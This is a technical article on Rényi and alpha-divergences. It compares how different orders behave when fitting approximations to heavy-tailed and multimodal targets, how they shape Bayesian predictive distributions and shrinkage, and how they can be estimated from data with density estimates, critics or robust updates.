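The divergence of the target P from the fit Q is infinite from order 4/3 upwards because the ratio p/q = ½e^(3x²/8) grows so fast in the tails. At x = 4, two standard deviations out for the target, P's density is 202 times Q's. At order 4/3, (p/q)^(4/3) grows exactly as fast as Q's density decays, so the integral is infinite. If the roles are swapped, the target is narrower than the fit, the ratio never exceeds 2, and the divergence is finite at every positive order.

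| Order | Target N(0, 4), fit N(0, 1) | Target N(0, 1), fit N(0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1 | 0.807 | 0.318 |
| 1.2 | 1.598 | 0.344 |
| 1.3 | 3.145 | 0.355 |
| 4/3 | ∞ | 0.358 |
| 2 | ∞ | 0.413 |
| ∞ | ∞ | 0.693 |

At order 1/2 the two columns agree because the divergence is symmetric there. Above 1/2, the loss is larger for a fit that is too narrow than for one that is too wide, and the difference grows with the order. *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers* (2019) describes this effect by calling higher orders "less forgiving".

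In several dimensions, the condition on the variance becomes a requirement that the weighted sum of the inverse covariance matrices, with weight α on the target and 1 − α on the fit, be positive definite. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) notes that this always holds between orders 0 and 1. Above order 1, the divergence is infinite if the fit is too narrow in a single direction, even if it is exact in every other direction.

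The order at which the divergence becomes infinite is a useful measure of how badly a fit misses the tails. In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) draw samples from Q, compute p/q for each, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, to the largest ratios. The reciprocal of its shape parameter k estimates the order up to which the Rényi divergence is finite. They consider a fit reliable if k is below 0.5, imperfect but useful between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7. For two normal distributions with the same mean and a fit narrower than the target, k is 1 − σ_Q²/σ_P². The fit N(0, 1) to the target N(0, 4) has k = 0.75, so it fails the test even though its forward KL is under one nat. It would need a variance of at least 1.2 to pass.

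Forward KL also adds across independent coordinates, so twenty coordinates like this one, at 0.807 nats each, total 16.1 nats. Jerfel, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that the number of samples from Q needed to estimate averages under P grows exponentially with the forward KL. Here that is roughly e^16.1, or about ten million samples.

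### Heavy-tailed targets

A standard Cauchy distribution has density 1/(π(1 + x²)), which falls so slowly that its variance is infinite. If we fit a normal distribution q to it, −ln q grows like x², so its average under the Cauchy target is infinite. Forward KL is therefore infinite for every normal fit, as are the divergences of all higher orders. *Testing the Isotropic Cauchy Hypothesis* (2024) proves the same for isotropic Cauchy distributions in any dimension, and also that reverse KL from an n-dimensional normal distribution grows only like half the logarithm of n.

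For the fit N(0, 1), reverse KL is 0.259 and the power divergence at order 1/2 is 0.434. The Rényi divergence is 0.230 at order 1/2, 1.38 at 0.9 and 6.53 at 0.99, and goes to infinity as the order approaches 1.

The order determines whether the Cauchy distribution has a best normal fit. Reverse KL selects a variance of 2.67 and order 1/2 a variance of 3.77. Forward KL selects none, and maximum likelihood on a growing sample of Cauchy data gives variances that increase without limit. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2018) argues that when the model is only an approximation, forward KL can match the tails but fit the centre of the distribution poorly, and the user may care more about the centre. Outliers in training data raise the same problem. The objection is weaker for someone who insures against extreme events.

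A fit with polynomial tails can do better. Suppose that far from zero p falls like |x|^(−a) and q like |x|^(−b). The integral of p^α q^(1−α) converges in the tails when αa − (α − 1)b > 1. *What's in a ball?* (2015) gives this condition in another form. For a Cauchy target (a = 2) and a Student-t fit with three degrees of freedom (b = 4), the divergence is finite at all positive orders below 1.5. When b > a, the condition becomes stricter as the order rises above 1.

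Forward KL can be finite when the divergence of every higher order is infinite, so raising the order even slightly above 1 is not safe in general. Van Erven and Harremoës give the example of a target with density e^(−2|x|) and a standard normal fit. Forward KL is only 0.169, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio of target to fitted density, which grows like x². At any order above 1, the integrand is the target density times a power of that ratio, and the power grows faster than the target density shrinks.

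### One Gaussian for two peaks

Let the target be an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and let the fit be a single normal distribution. Minimizing forward KL matches the target's mean and variance, which gives mean 0 and variance 10. This fit covers both peaks, but it puts 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target has 2.3%. Minimizing reverse KL gives a mean of 2.98 and a variance of 1.05, or the mirror image with mean −2.98. Either fit misses the half of the target around the other peak, and its reverse KL divergence is close to ln 2.

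For the orders between them, Minka proves a condition that any best fit must meet. Form the hybrid density proportional to p^α q^(1−α). At every order except 0, the mean and variance of Q must equal those of the hybrid. *Expectation Propagation performs a smoothed gradient descent* (2016) derives the same condition with the exponents the other way round. At order 1 the hybrid is the target itself, and at lower orders it moves towards Q. Solving the condition numerically and comparing the solutions gives these best fits:

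| Order | Mean | Variance | Power divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reverse KL) | ±2.98 | 1.05 | 0.689 |
| 0.1 | ±2.98 | 1.06 | 0.739 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 8.43 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 9.30 | 0.564 |
| 1 (forward KL) | 0 | 10 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0 | 10.45 | 0.421 |

The best fit jumps from one peak to the centre at an order of about 0.115, where a narrow fit on one peak and a wide fit across both have the same divergence, 0.747. The variance changes little on either side of the jump. Even under reverse KL, the wide fit (mean 0, variance 7.5, divergence 0.84) is a local minimum, so an optimiser that starts from a broad distribution may stay there and miss the better fit on one peak.

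The order at which the jump occurs depends on how far apart the peaks are. At order 1/2, the wide fit is better until the peaks lie about 4.75 standard deviations from the centre, and the narrow fit is better beyond that. At order 0.9, this distance is about 1,050 standard deviations. Such a distance exists for every order below 1, so the best fit eventually covers only one of two equal peaks as they move apart. *A Geometric View of Posterior Approximation* (2015) fits one normal distribution to the mixture 0.7 N(0, 1) + 0.3 N(5, 1). Reverse KL captures only one peak there, while order 1/2 gives a fit similar to that of forward KL. At orders between 0 and 1, the fit tends to miss a peak far from the main mass.

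The best approximation sometimes changes continuously with the order instead of jumping. Minka considers two binary variables that must be equal, both 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4, and approximates them by independent variables. At every order up to 1/2, the best approximation sets both variables to 1 with certainty. Above order 1/2, its probability that each variable is 0 rises continuously from zero to 0.036 at order 0.6, 0.161 at order 0.75 and the true value of 0.25 at order 1, then approaches 0.366 as the order goes to infinity. Only order 1 gives each variable the right probabilities, but it also gives a total probability of 3/8 to unequal pairs, which are impossible under the true distribution.

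### Why the orders between 0 and 1 are equivalent, and what that leaves out

The bounds that tie together the Rényi divergences between orders 0 and 1 follow in two steps. Skew symmetry turns D_α(P‖Q) into D_{1−α}(Q‖P) times α/(1 − α). Since α ≤ β implies 1 − α ≥ 1 − β, growth with the order gives D_{1−α}(Q‖P) ≥ D_{1−β}(Q‖P). Turning the right-hand side back by skew symmetry gives

((1 − α)/α) D_α(P‖Q) ≥ ((1 − β)/β) D_β(P‖Q)

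With α = 1/2, this means D_β is at most β/(1 − β) times D_{1/2}. The factor is 9 at order 0.9, 99 at order 0.99 and 999 at order 0.999. For the Cauchy target, the divergence does grow, increasing 6-fold from order 1/2 to order 0.9 and 28-fold from order 1/2 to order 0.99.

The same thing happens near order 0, where the divergence divided by its order, D_α/α, tends to reverse KL. Below order 1/2, D_α/α is at most D_{1/2}/α. This bound is 100 times D_{1/2} at order 0.01 and grows without limit as the order falls to 0. A small divergence at order 1/2 therefore bounds neither forward nor reverse KL.

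The middle orders behave alike because total variation bounds their divergences from above and below. Let ε be the total variation, half the sum of |p − q|, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn Q into P. The weighted geometric mean of p and q is never less than the smaller of the two, so the affinity is at least 1 − ε, and the power divergence is at most ε/(α(1 − α)). If 1% of the probability is misplaced, the divergence is at most 0.04 at order 1/2, 0.11 at order 0.9 and 1.01 at order 0.99, wherever that 1% goes. The generalised Pinsker inequality gives a lower bound, so at any order strictly between 0 and 1 the divergence goes to zero exactly when the total variation does.

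Despite the equivalence, the order can change which of two imperfect fits has the lower divergence. In the two-peak example, the narrow fit has the lower divergence at order 0.1 and the wide fit at order 0.2, although the bounds hold for both fits.

### When the order makes little difference

The orders nearly agree when the family comes close to the target, as their shared quadratic approximation implies. With the two peaks at −1 and 1, for example, the target has a single hump. Both forward and reverse KL then select mean 0, but forward KL selects variance 2 and reverse KL selects 1.94.

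For orders above 1, the ratio has to be close to 1 in the tails as well as in the centre. A target that is normal except for a one-in-a-billion chance of a draw from a Cauchy distribution is within one in a billion of its normal part in total variation distance, and the power divergence between them at order 1/2 is below four in a billion. But forward KL and every divergence of higher order are infinite for any normal fit.

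## Which prediction is best when the loss is an alpha-divergence?

A learner with finite data has a posterior over many candidates for the true distribution, but must predict the next observation with a single distribution. Zhu and Rohwer proposed scoring this prediction by its divergence from each candidate, averaged over the posterior.

The loss is averaged over a prior on the possible true distributions because, if the truth is fixed, the best learning rule is the one that always outputs it, whatever the data. If the coin is fair, for example, a rule that always outputs "fair" has zero loss even though it ignores the tosses. Averaging removes this advantage. A rule then minimises the average loss exactly when, for almost every sample, it outputs the distribution with the lowest average divergence under the posterior, so the problem reduces to one minimisation per sample.

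### The power-mean rule

John Aitchison proved in 1975 that the usual predictive distribution is the best prediction under forward KL. Corcuera and Giummolè (1999), in *A Generalized Bayes Rule for Prediction*, gave the corresponding rule for any alpha-divergence, which Zhu and Rohwer had found a few years earlier. Zhu and Rohwer's parameter δ is the order α used here. Most later statistical papers put Amari's exponent on the prediction, and their parameter a corresponds to α = (1 − a)/2.

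Write ⟨ ⟩ for the posterior average over candidates p, and let q be the announcement. Since q is the same for every candidate, the average acts only on p^α:

⟨A_α(p‖q)⟩ = (1 − ∫ ⟨p^α⟩ q^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α))

Now define r = ⟨p^α⟩^(1/α), let T = ∫ r be its total, and let q* = r/T be its rescaled version. Then ⟨p^α⟩ equals T^α (q*)^α, and substituting this gives

⟨A_α(p‖q)⟩ = (1 − T^α) / (α(1 − α)) + T^α A_α(q*‖q)

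Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = q*. The best prediction therefore comes from raising each candidate density to the power α, averaging over the posterior, raising the average to the power 1/α and rescaling so that the result integrates to one. When α = 1, this is the ordinary average. As α falls to 0, the power mean becomes a geometric mean, so q* is proportional to e^⟨ln p⟩. The power applies to the density of the next outcome, whereas a fractional posterior applies a power to the likelihood of past data.

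The best prediction does not depend on how we label the parameters or code the outcomes. The posterior mode does depend on the parameter labels, because it moves when we describe a coin by its log-odds instead of its probability of heads.

The best prediction depends on the order of the divergence. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to two candidates, N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1). At order 1, the best prediction is the two-peaked mixture of the candidates. At order 0, it is N(0, 1), which is centred where neither candidate puts much probability. At order 1/2, it is a mixture with 98.9% of its weight on the two original peaks and 1.1% on N(0, 1).

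The order-0 answer differs from the single normal distribution fitted to this mixture by reverse KL, which settles on one of the peaks. The earlier fit minimised the divergence to the averaged density, whereas the learner here minimises the average of the divergences to each candidate. N(0, 1) is 4.5 nats from each candidate, while N(3, 1) is 0 nats from one and 18 from the other, an average of 9. Under forward KL the two problems always have the same solution, because their objectives differ by a quantity that does not depend on q.

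The Rényi divergence has no such simple rule. It is the logarithm of the affinity that gets averaged, and the best q satisfies

q^α ∝ ⟨p^α / affinity(p, q)⟩

The unknown q appears on both sides, and dividing by the affinity gives badly fitted candidates their extra weight.

### A normal distribution with unknown mean

Let the observations come from N(μ, 1) with μ unknown, and let the prior be flat. After n observations with mean x̄, the posterior for μ is N(x̄, 1/n). A normal density with variance 1, raised to the power α, is proportional to one with variance 1/α. Averaging over the posterior adds 1/n, and the 1/α root multiplies the variance by α. The best prediction is

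N(x̄, 1 + α/n)

With ten observations, the predictive variance is 1.10 at order 1, 1.05 at order 1/2 and 1.00 at order 0. Order 1 therefore includes all the uncertainty about the mean, order 1/2 includes half of it and order 0 ignores it. Order 0 matches a common default, plugging the estimated mean into the model. It gives a plug-in prediction in every exponential family, because the geometric mean of members is again a member.

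The average losses show how much the choice matters at this sample size:

| Announced variance | Average forward KL | Average reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| 1.05 | 0.0482 | 0.0506 |
| 1.10 | 0.0477 | 0.0523 |

After ten observations, using the prediction for the wrong order raises the average loss by about 5%. The increase is larger after one observation, when the best variances are 2 for forward KL, 1.5 for order 1/2 and 1 for reverse KL. Plugging in the mean then gives an average forward KL of 0.500, compared with 0.347 for the best prediction. At order 1/2, averaging Rényi divergences instead of alpha-divergences changes the best variance from 1.5 to 1.618 after one observation, and from 1.050 to 1.051 after ten.

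When the variance is also unknown, choosing a lower order gives a best prediction with thinner tails. Maruyama and Strawderman (2010), in *Bayesian predictive densities for linear regression models under α-divergence loss*, showed that for regression with n observations and k coefficients, the best prediction under the standard invariant prior is a Student-t distribution with (n − k)/α degrees of freedom. For ten observations and one unknown mean, that is 9 degrees at order 1 and 18 at order 1/2, and at order 0 it is a normal distribution. The probability of an outcome more than four scale units from the centre is 0.31% at order 1, 0.08% at order 1/2 and 0.006% at order 0.

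Order 1 has another advantage when the learner must predict several observations. The best joint prediction for two future observations has covariance α/n between them. Once the learner sees the first, this joint prediction implies a variance of 1 + α/(n + α) for the second. Applying the rule directly to all n + 1 observations instead gives 1 + α/(n + 1). At order 1/2 with n = 1, these variances are 1.33 and 1.25. They agree for every n only at orders 0 and 1. At other orders, the best forecast of a sequence is not the product of the best one-step forecasts.

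### Counts and unseen outcomes

For outcomes in categories, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns each category i a pseudo-count a_i. The posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution, with the observed counts added to the pseudo-counts. If c_i is the sum for category i and Γ is the gamma function, the rule gives category i a probability proportional to

(Γ(c_i + α) / Γ(c_i))^(1/α)

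At order 1 this is c_i, the familiar smoothed count. At order 0 it is e^ψ(c_i), where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ.

The table applies the rule to ten coin tosses with a pseudo-count of 1 for each side. The last column uses a pseudo-count of 0.1, which might suit a large vocabulary, and compares a word that never appeared with a word that appeared once.

| Order | Tails after nine heads in ten | Tails after ten heads in ten | Unseen word ÷ word seen once |
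|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.138 | 0.051 | 1/22,026 |
| 1/2 | 0.153 | 0.068 | 1/36 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 1/11 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.110 | 1/4.6 |

The order α makes little difference for categories with decent counts, but it can change the prediction for unseen ones by several powers of ten. The ratio in the last column is (a/(a + α))^(1/α), which falls to e^(−1/a) as α goes to 0. With a pseudo-count of 0.1, many candidates in the posterior give the unseen word a tiny probability, and a geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny values.

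The order also affects which prior counts as neutral. Zhu and Rohwer define a uniform prior for each order, which for categorical data is the Dirichlet distribution with every pseudo-count equal to the order. The maximum-likelihood estimate mixes two orders, because it is the order-1 prediction under the order-0 uniform prior.

### Which part of the error the learner can avoid

The formula for ⟨A_α(p‖q)⟩ splits the expected loss into two terms. The first depends only on the posterior, so no announcement can reduce it. The second measures how far the announcement is from the best one. For the coin with nine heads in ten tosses and a uniform prior, the expected order-1/2 loss of the maximum-likelihood estimate (0.9, 0.1) is 0.0526. Of this, 0.0397 is unavoidable and 0.0129 comes from announcing a distribution other than the best one.

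Zhu and Rohwer (1995), in *Information Geometric Measurements of Generalisation*, also allow for a learner whose model cannot express the best prediction. They split the loss into statistical error, approximation error and avoidable error. The normal example shows all three under forward KL if the learner can predict only normal distributions with variance 1 and carelessly averages nine of the ten observations.

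- Statistical error is 0.0477, the average loss of the ideal prediction N(x̄, 1.1).
- Approximation error is 0.0023, the divergence from N(x̄, 1.1) to N(x̄, 1), which is the best that the restricted model can do.
- Avoidable error is 0.0056 on average, the cost of ignoring one observation.

The terms add up to 0.0556, the expected loss of the careless learner. The exact split between the last two requires the model to be convex in a sense that depends on the order of the divergence. Zhu and Rohwer point out that multilayer neural networks usually are not convex in this sense, so the average loss can have several local minima within such a model.

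The split also depends on the prior, because the prior determines the posterior, so someone who distrusts the prior needs a different kind of guarantee. Zhu and Rohwer conclude that comparing two learning rules makes sense only after fixing the prior, the divergence and the model.

### Guarantees for every possible truth

The alternative is to fix the truth and average the loss over samples, which gives a risk for each possible truth. One prediction dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one truth. A prediction is minimax if no other has a lower worst-case risk.

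Corcuera and Giummolè study this risk as the sample grows, for curved exponential families, which are smooth surfaces inside an exponential family. They show that, for any prior, their rule has lower risk than the plug-in density built from a maximum-likelihood estimate with a matching bias correction. Their companion paper, *On the relationship between α connections and the asymptotic properties of predictive distributions* (1999), relates the best small shift away from the plug-in density to the geometry associated with the order. *Information Geometry of Generalized Bayesian Prediction Using α-Divergences as Loss Functions* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) derives large-sample expansions of the generalised predictions and compares their risks under different priors.

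These improvements are small when the sample is large. In the normal example, the rule's advantage over the plug-in density is about α²/(4n²), while the risk is about 1/(2n). With ten observations and order 1/2, the advantage is 0.0006 and the risk is 0.049.

Changing the prior can reduce the loss much more. Under order 0, the loss of a normal prediction with the right variance is the squared error of its centre, divided by twice that variance. Predicting under reverse KL is therefore the same problem as estimating a mean. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that, in three or more dimensions, pulling the sample mean slightly towards a fixed point lowers the expected squared error whatever the true mean is. The James–Stein estimator, which does this with a simple formula, reduces the expected squared error in ten dimensions by 80% if the true mean is at that point, and by less the further away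 it is.

The same gain carries over to forward KL. With ten coordinates of variance 1 and ten observations of each, the flat-prior prediction has a forward KL risk of 0.477. Its extra variance lowers the risk by only 0.023 compared with the plug-in density. If the true mean is at the shrinkage point, moving the prediction's centre by the James–Stein formula reduces the risk to 0.113.

Maruyama, Matsuda and Ohnishi (2019), in *Harmonic Bayesian Prediction Under α-Divergence*, ask whether shrinkage helps at orders between 0 and 1. They prove that the flat-prior prediction is minimax at all these orders, and the best among predictions that shift with the data. They then replace the flat prior with Stein's harmonic prior, whose density is ‖μ‖^(−(d−2)) in d dimensions. This prior favours means near the origin, so using it multiplies the flat-prior prediction by a factor that raises the density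 of outcomes toward the origin.

The harmonic prior gives a prediction that dominates the flat one, but at intermediate orders the proof needs enough past data. Let the learner use n observations to predict the mean of m future ones. If 1/α is a whole number of at least 2, the proof requires

m/n ≤ (d + 2) / (2d(1 − α))

At other orders it requires a more complicated and usually stricter limit. In four dimensions the limits are:

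| Order | Largest m/n with a proof |
|---|---|
| 0 (reverse KL) | no limit |
| 1/4 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 1/2 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1 (forward KL) | no limit |

At order 1/2 the condition holds for predicting one future observation from any sample, but at order 0.9 it requires at least twenty observations. The jumps come from an inequality in the proof that is loose when 1/α is just above a whole number. Maruyama and colleagues conjecture that the simple limit, which would be 7.5 at order 0.9, holds at every order. Their simulations at orders 0.3 and 0.75 are consistent with this. When they raised m/n to several times the limit, the harmonic prior sometimes appeared to do worse for means far from the origin, but the simulation error was too large to be sure.

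A cruder kind of prediction avoids the restriction. It moves the centre towards the origin by a James–Stein-type formula and keeps the variance at its flat-prior value. Maruyama and colleagues cite a theorem by Malay Ghosh and co-authors showing that such predictions dominate the flat-prior prediction at any ratio of m to n. However, these predictions are not the Bayes prediction for any stated prior, so they lack the posterior optimality that motivated the power-mean rule.

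When the variance is unknown, improvement is possible even in one or two dimensions. Maruyama and Strawderman prove this at order 0, where the prediction also needs an estimate of the variance, and a better variance estimate exists in any dimension. They leave the intermediate orders open. Outside normal models, *Markov potential priors for prediction in Gamma models* (2026) proves a similar result for gamma distributions under forward KL. In three or more dimensions, a prior that shrinks towards any chosen set of scales beats the standard Jeffreys prior and is minimax.

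### Shrinkage tuned to the order

Domination theorems leave open where to shrink to and how strongly. George, Mukherjee and Yano (2021), in *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation of Predictive Densities Under α-Divergences*, choose both from the data. Their model has many coordinates with known but different variances. Coordinate i has one past observation x with variance σ² and a future one with variance ν². If its mean comes from a normal prior with centre η and variance τ, the best prediction at order α is normal with

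centre ωx + (1 − ω)η and variance ν² + αωσ², where ω = τ/(τ + σ²)

A small τ means strong shrinkage. It also lowers the predictive variance, because the learner is more certain of the mean.

Most practitioners choose η and τ to make the data as probable as possible. George and colleagues instead choose them to minimise an estimate of the risk at the given order. For orders between 0 and 1, the risk depends on the expected affinity, whose logarithm is a sum over coordinates. Each term contains the unknown squared distance of a mean from η, which (x − η)² − σ² estimates without bias. They prove that as the number of coordinates grows, the chosen η and τ approach the values that someone who knew the true means would pick.

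The test of the method used order 1/2 and 1,000 coordinates. The table gives the excess risk over the informed choice, adjusted for dimension.

| Simulated means and variances | Tuned to the risk | Tuned by maximum likelihood | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal means, independent of the variances | 0.05% | 0.19% | 25% |
| Uniform means, independent of the variances | 0.23% | 0.65% | 48% |
| Means equal to the ratio ν²/σ² | 0.21% | 4.81% | 70% |
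| The same, with unbounded ratios | 0.51% | 23.07% | 119% |
| Two groups with different ratios and spreads | 0.55% | 23.00% | 106% |
| Means equal to the ratio, non-normal noise | 0.19% | 5.67% | 73% |

Maximum likelihood does almost as well when the means are unrelated to the variances. It fails when they are related, because it fits the past observations without accounting for how much each coordinate matters for the future loss. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the order, because it omits a method that minimises the estimated forward KL risk and is then evaluated under the order-1/2 loss.

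## Can an alpha-divergence loss be estimated from data?

A learner comparing fitted models usually has only held-out test data, which are enough to rank the models by forward KL. At any other order, the learner must also estimate the unknown density p or its ratio to q.

### Why log loss can rank models

When a learner compares two models Q and R by forward KL, the unknown average of ln p cancels:

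KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖R) = E_P[−ln q] − E_P[−ln r]

The right-hand side is a difference of expected log losses, which the learner can estimate by averaging log losses on held-out data. For a fair coin, the models (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) have expected log losses of 1.204 and 0.780. These differ by 0.424, as do their forward KLs, 0.511 and 0.087. The learner can therefore rank the models by forward KL, but cannot tell how far either is from P without knowing the entropy of P.

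The affinity is an average over P too:

affinity = E_P[(q/p)^(1−α)]

Here the quantity to average contains p(x), which the learner does not know, and no rewriting can remove it. An average over P is linear in P, so if P is an equal mixture of two distributions, a model's expected score under P is the mean of its expected scores under the two. The same must hold for the difference between two models' expected scores. A fair coin provides a test, since it is an equal mixture of a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. The table compares the models Q = (0.9, 0.1) and R = (0.5, 0.5).

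| True coin | Forward KL of Q minus that of R | Order-1/2 power divergence of Q minus that of R |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | −0.588 | −0.966 |
| Always tails | 1.609 | 1.564 |
| Mean of the two rows above | 0.511 | 0.299 |
| Fair | 0.511 | 0.422 |

The order-1/2 power divergence fails the test that forward KL passes, so no score on single tosses can reproduce differences in that divergence. The Rényi divergence also fails, with 0.511 against 0.223.

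### What other scores can measure

Log loss is one of many proper losses, also called proper scores, whose expected value is lowest for the true distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews them. Each proper loss has a divergence, which is the extra expected loss from predicting Q when the truth is P. For the Brier score it is the sum of (p − q)², and for the continuous ranked probability score it is the integral of the squared difference between the cumulative distribution functions. Held-out data can rank models by any of these divergences.

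As Jeon and Van Roy observe, forward KL is the only f-divergence that comes from a proper scoring rule, so no other alpha-divergence can be estimated this way. The divergences that do come from proper scoring rules are Bregman divergences, which measure how far a convex function lies above its tangent. Purkayastha and Basu (2020) use Bregman divergences for robust fitting in *On minimum Bregman divergence inference*. With scores other than log loss, the divergence can change with how the data are represented. For densities, the Brier divergence ∫(p − q)² falls by a factor of 100 when the unit changes from metres to centimetres. *Proper Scoring and Sufficiency* (2015) proves that, with three or more outcomes, a Bregman divergence must be a multiple of KL if it keeps its value whenever someone condenses the data without losing information about which of the two distributions produced them.

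Log loss is also the only differentiable proper score that depends on the forecast solely through its density at the observed outcome. This makes it easy to compute, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that it harshly penalises a forecast with too little density at the outcome, even if most of its probability lies close by. They also stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect models differently even with unlimited data.

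### Putting a density estimate in place of the truth

The most direct way to use another order is to estimate p and compute the divergence from the estimate. For categorical outcomes, the observed frequencies work as the estimate. They fail for continuous data because any continuous Q gives zero probability to the finite set of sampled points. The affinity is then zero, and the order-1/2 power divergence is 4 for every such model.

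A kernel density estimate avoids this by placing a small bump on each observation and averaging the bumps. Beran (1977), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models*, introduced an estimator that can use this density estimate. It selects the model density with the smallest Hellinger distance to the estimated density, which is equivalent to minimising the power divergence or the Rényi divergence at order 1/2. Beran proved that the estimator is asymptotically efficient, meaning that when the model is correct, its large-sample variance matches that of maximum likelihood. It is also minimax robust for small departures from the model, measured in Hellinger distance.

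These two properties usually conflict, because limiting the influence of outliers tends to waste information when the data are clean. They don't conflict here because, if the model is right, the density estimate converges to a member of the model, and near a perfect fit the order makes little difference. Purkayastha and Basu report that every minimum f-divergence estimator is therefore fully efficient under standard conditions.

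The standard measure of robustness is the influence curve, the effect on the estimate of adding a tiny share of bad data at a given point. Lindsay (1994), *Efficiency Versus Robustness*, shows that the influence curve is a poor guide for these estimators and replaces it with a function that describes how strongly an excess of data over the model's prediction affects the fit. The paper also gives a 50% breakdown result, where the breakdown point is the share of bad data needed to move an estimate arbitrarily far.

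Other density estimates can replace the kernel estimate. *Asymptotic Properties for Methods Combining Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates* (Wu and Hooker, 2018) uses a Bayesian estimate based on random histograms and proves that the method remains efficient and robust. *Density estimation for Hellinger via minimum-distance estimators* (Compton and Li, 2026) learns the density itself, with error measured in Hellinger distance. For one-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, its algorithm runs in nearly linear time and needs close to the minimum number of samples.

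### Training a critic

A second approach needs samples from P and Q but no density estimate. Birrell and colleagues prove that, for every order except 0 and 1,

D_α(P‖Q)/α = the highest value over functions g of ln E_P[e^((α−1)g)] / (α − 1) − ln E_Q[e^(αg)] / α

They call the first argument Q, so P and Q are swapped here. The best g is ln(p/q). A learner replaces the two expectations with sample averages and trains a neural network, the critic, to maximize the right-hand side. For the fair coin and Q = (0.9, 0.1) at order 1/2, the best critic outputs −0.588 on heads and 1.609 on tails, which gives the exact value, 0.446. A critic with outputs half as large gives only 0.33.

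This shortfall matters when a learner ranks models, because each model needs its own critic. A model can appear closer to P merely because its critic trained badly.

The sample sizes in the theoretical guarantees are very large. Birrell and colleagues prove a sufficient sample size for a critic whose output never exceeds M in absolute value. It grows with the square of the larger of e^(2αM)/α and e^(2(1−α)M)/(1−α). A critic can represent a ratio p/q of 1,000 only if M is at least 6.9. For an error of 0.1 at order 1/2, the bound is then more than 12 billion samples times a factor that grows with the number of network weights. At order 0.9, the bound is roughly 20,000 times larger.

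Estimates can be more accurate in practice than this bound suggests. Birrell and colleagues passed two four-dimensional Gaussian distributions through the same one-to-one nonlinear map into 5,000 dimensions. By the data-processing inequality, the map leaves the divergence unchanged, so they could compare their estimates with the exact value. At the orders that worked, the relative error fell steadily as the sample grew, roughly like n^(−1.4). Training failed to converge at order 0.9 and for KL. The good result also depends on the hidden four-dimensional structure. On 25-dimensional distributions without such structure, a small network performed poorly and sometimes failed to converge.

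When experimenters choose P, they can skip the critic and average (q/p)^(1−α) directly over samples from P. At order 1/2 each term has variance at most 1, so 10,000 samples give the affinity with a standard error of at most 0.01. Such simulations can test a fitting method, but they cannot identify which model is closest to the source of a real dataset. The approximation problems in variational inference are easier because the target density is known up to a constant.

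### An example with outliers

Held-out log loss is simple to compute. The usual reason to estimate an alpha-divergence instead is that the model is wrong and the learner does not want a few observations to dominate the fit. Suppose 95% of the data come from N(0, 1) and 5% are outliers from N(10, 1), and the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean.

Forward KL selects the mean of the target, 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. At order 1/2, the affinity with a fit of mean μ is approximately

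0.975 e^(−μ²/8) + 0.224 e^(−(10−μ)²/8)

where the numbers in front are the square roots of 0.95 and 0.05. Near μ = 0 the second term is below one in a million, so it barely moves the maximum. Numerical integration of the exact affinity puts the best mean at 0.000004. The table gives the best mean at several orders, along with the total variation distance between the best fit and the target, which is the share of probability that the fit misplaces.

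| Order | Best mean | Probability misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.000004 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 15% |
| 1 (forward KL) | 0.50 | 22% |
| 2 | 4.71 | 98% |

At order 2, the fit lies almost halfway between the two groups, where there is hardly any data, because the penalty for underestimating either group grows quickly. At order 1/2, there is a second local minimum near a mean of 10, with a power divergence of 3.11, compared with 0.10 at the best fit. An optimiser that starts among the outliers may stop at the second minimum.

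### A Bayesian update for a wrong model

Jewson, Smith and Holmes turn this kind of fit into a Bayesian method. When no parameter setting is true, a posterior needs some other target, and standard Bayesian updating targets the parameter that minimises forward KL. A more general rule, due to Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, multiplies the prior by e^(−loss) for any chosen loss on the data. Jewson and colleagues insert the loss for the power divergence, with p̂ as a density estimate and q_θ as the model density:

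posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp( Σ p̂(x_i)^(α−1) q_θ(x_i)^(1−α) / (α(1−α)) )

The sum is the affinity with the average over P replaced by a sum over the data and p replaced by p̂. Each observation influences the parameters with a weight proportional to (q_θ/p̂)^(1−α), whereas standard updating weights all observations equally. In the outlier example at order 1/2, with an accurate density estimate and the fit at N(0, 1), the weight is about 6 × 10^(−11) for an observation at 10 and about 1.03 for one near 0.

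Jewson and colleagues justify this by its effect on decisions. If the total variation distance between the model and the truth is at most ε, and utilities are bounded by 1, then someone who picks the best decision according to the model loses at most 2ε in expected utility compared with someone who knows the truth. In the example, this bound is 0.10 for the order-1/2 fit and 0.44 for the forward KL fit. A small total variation distance limits the power divergence at orders between 0 and 1 but not forward KL, so a standard posterior can give almost no weight to a model that would support good decisions. The argument no longer applies when losses are unbounded, and Jewson and colleagues recommend forward KL when the tails matter, as in setting betting odds.

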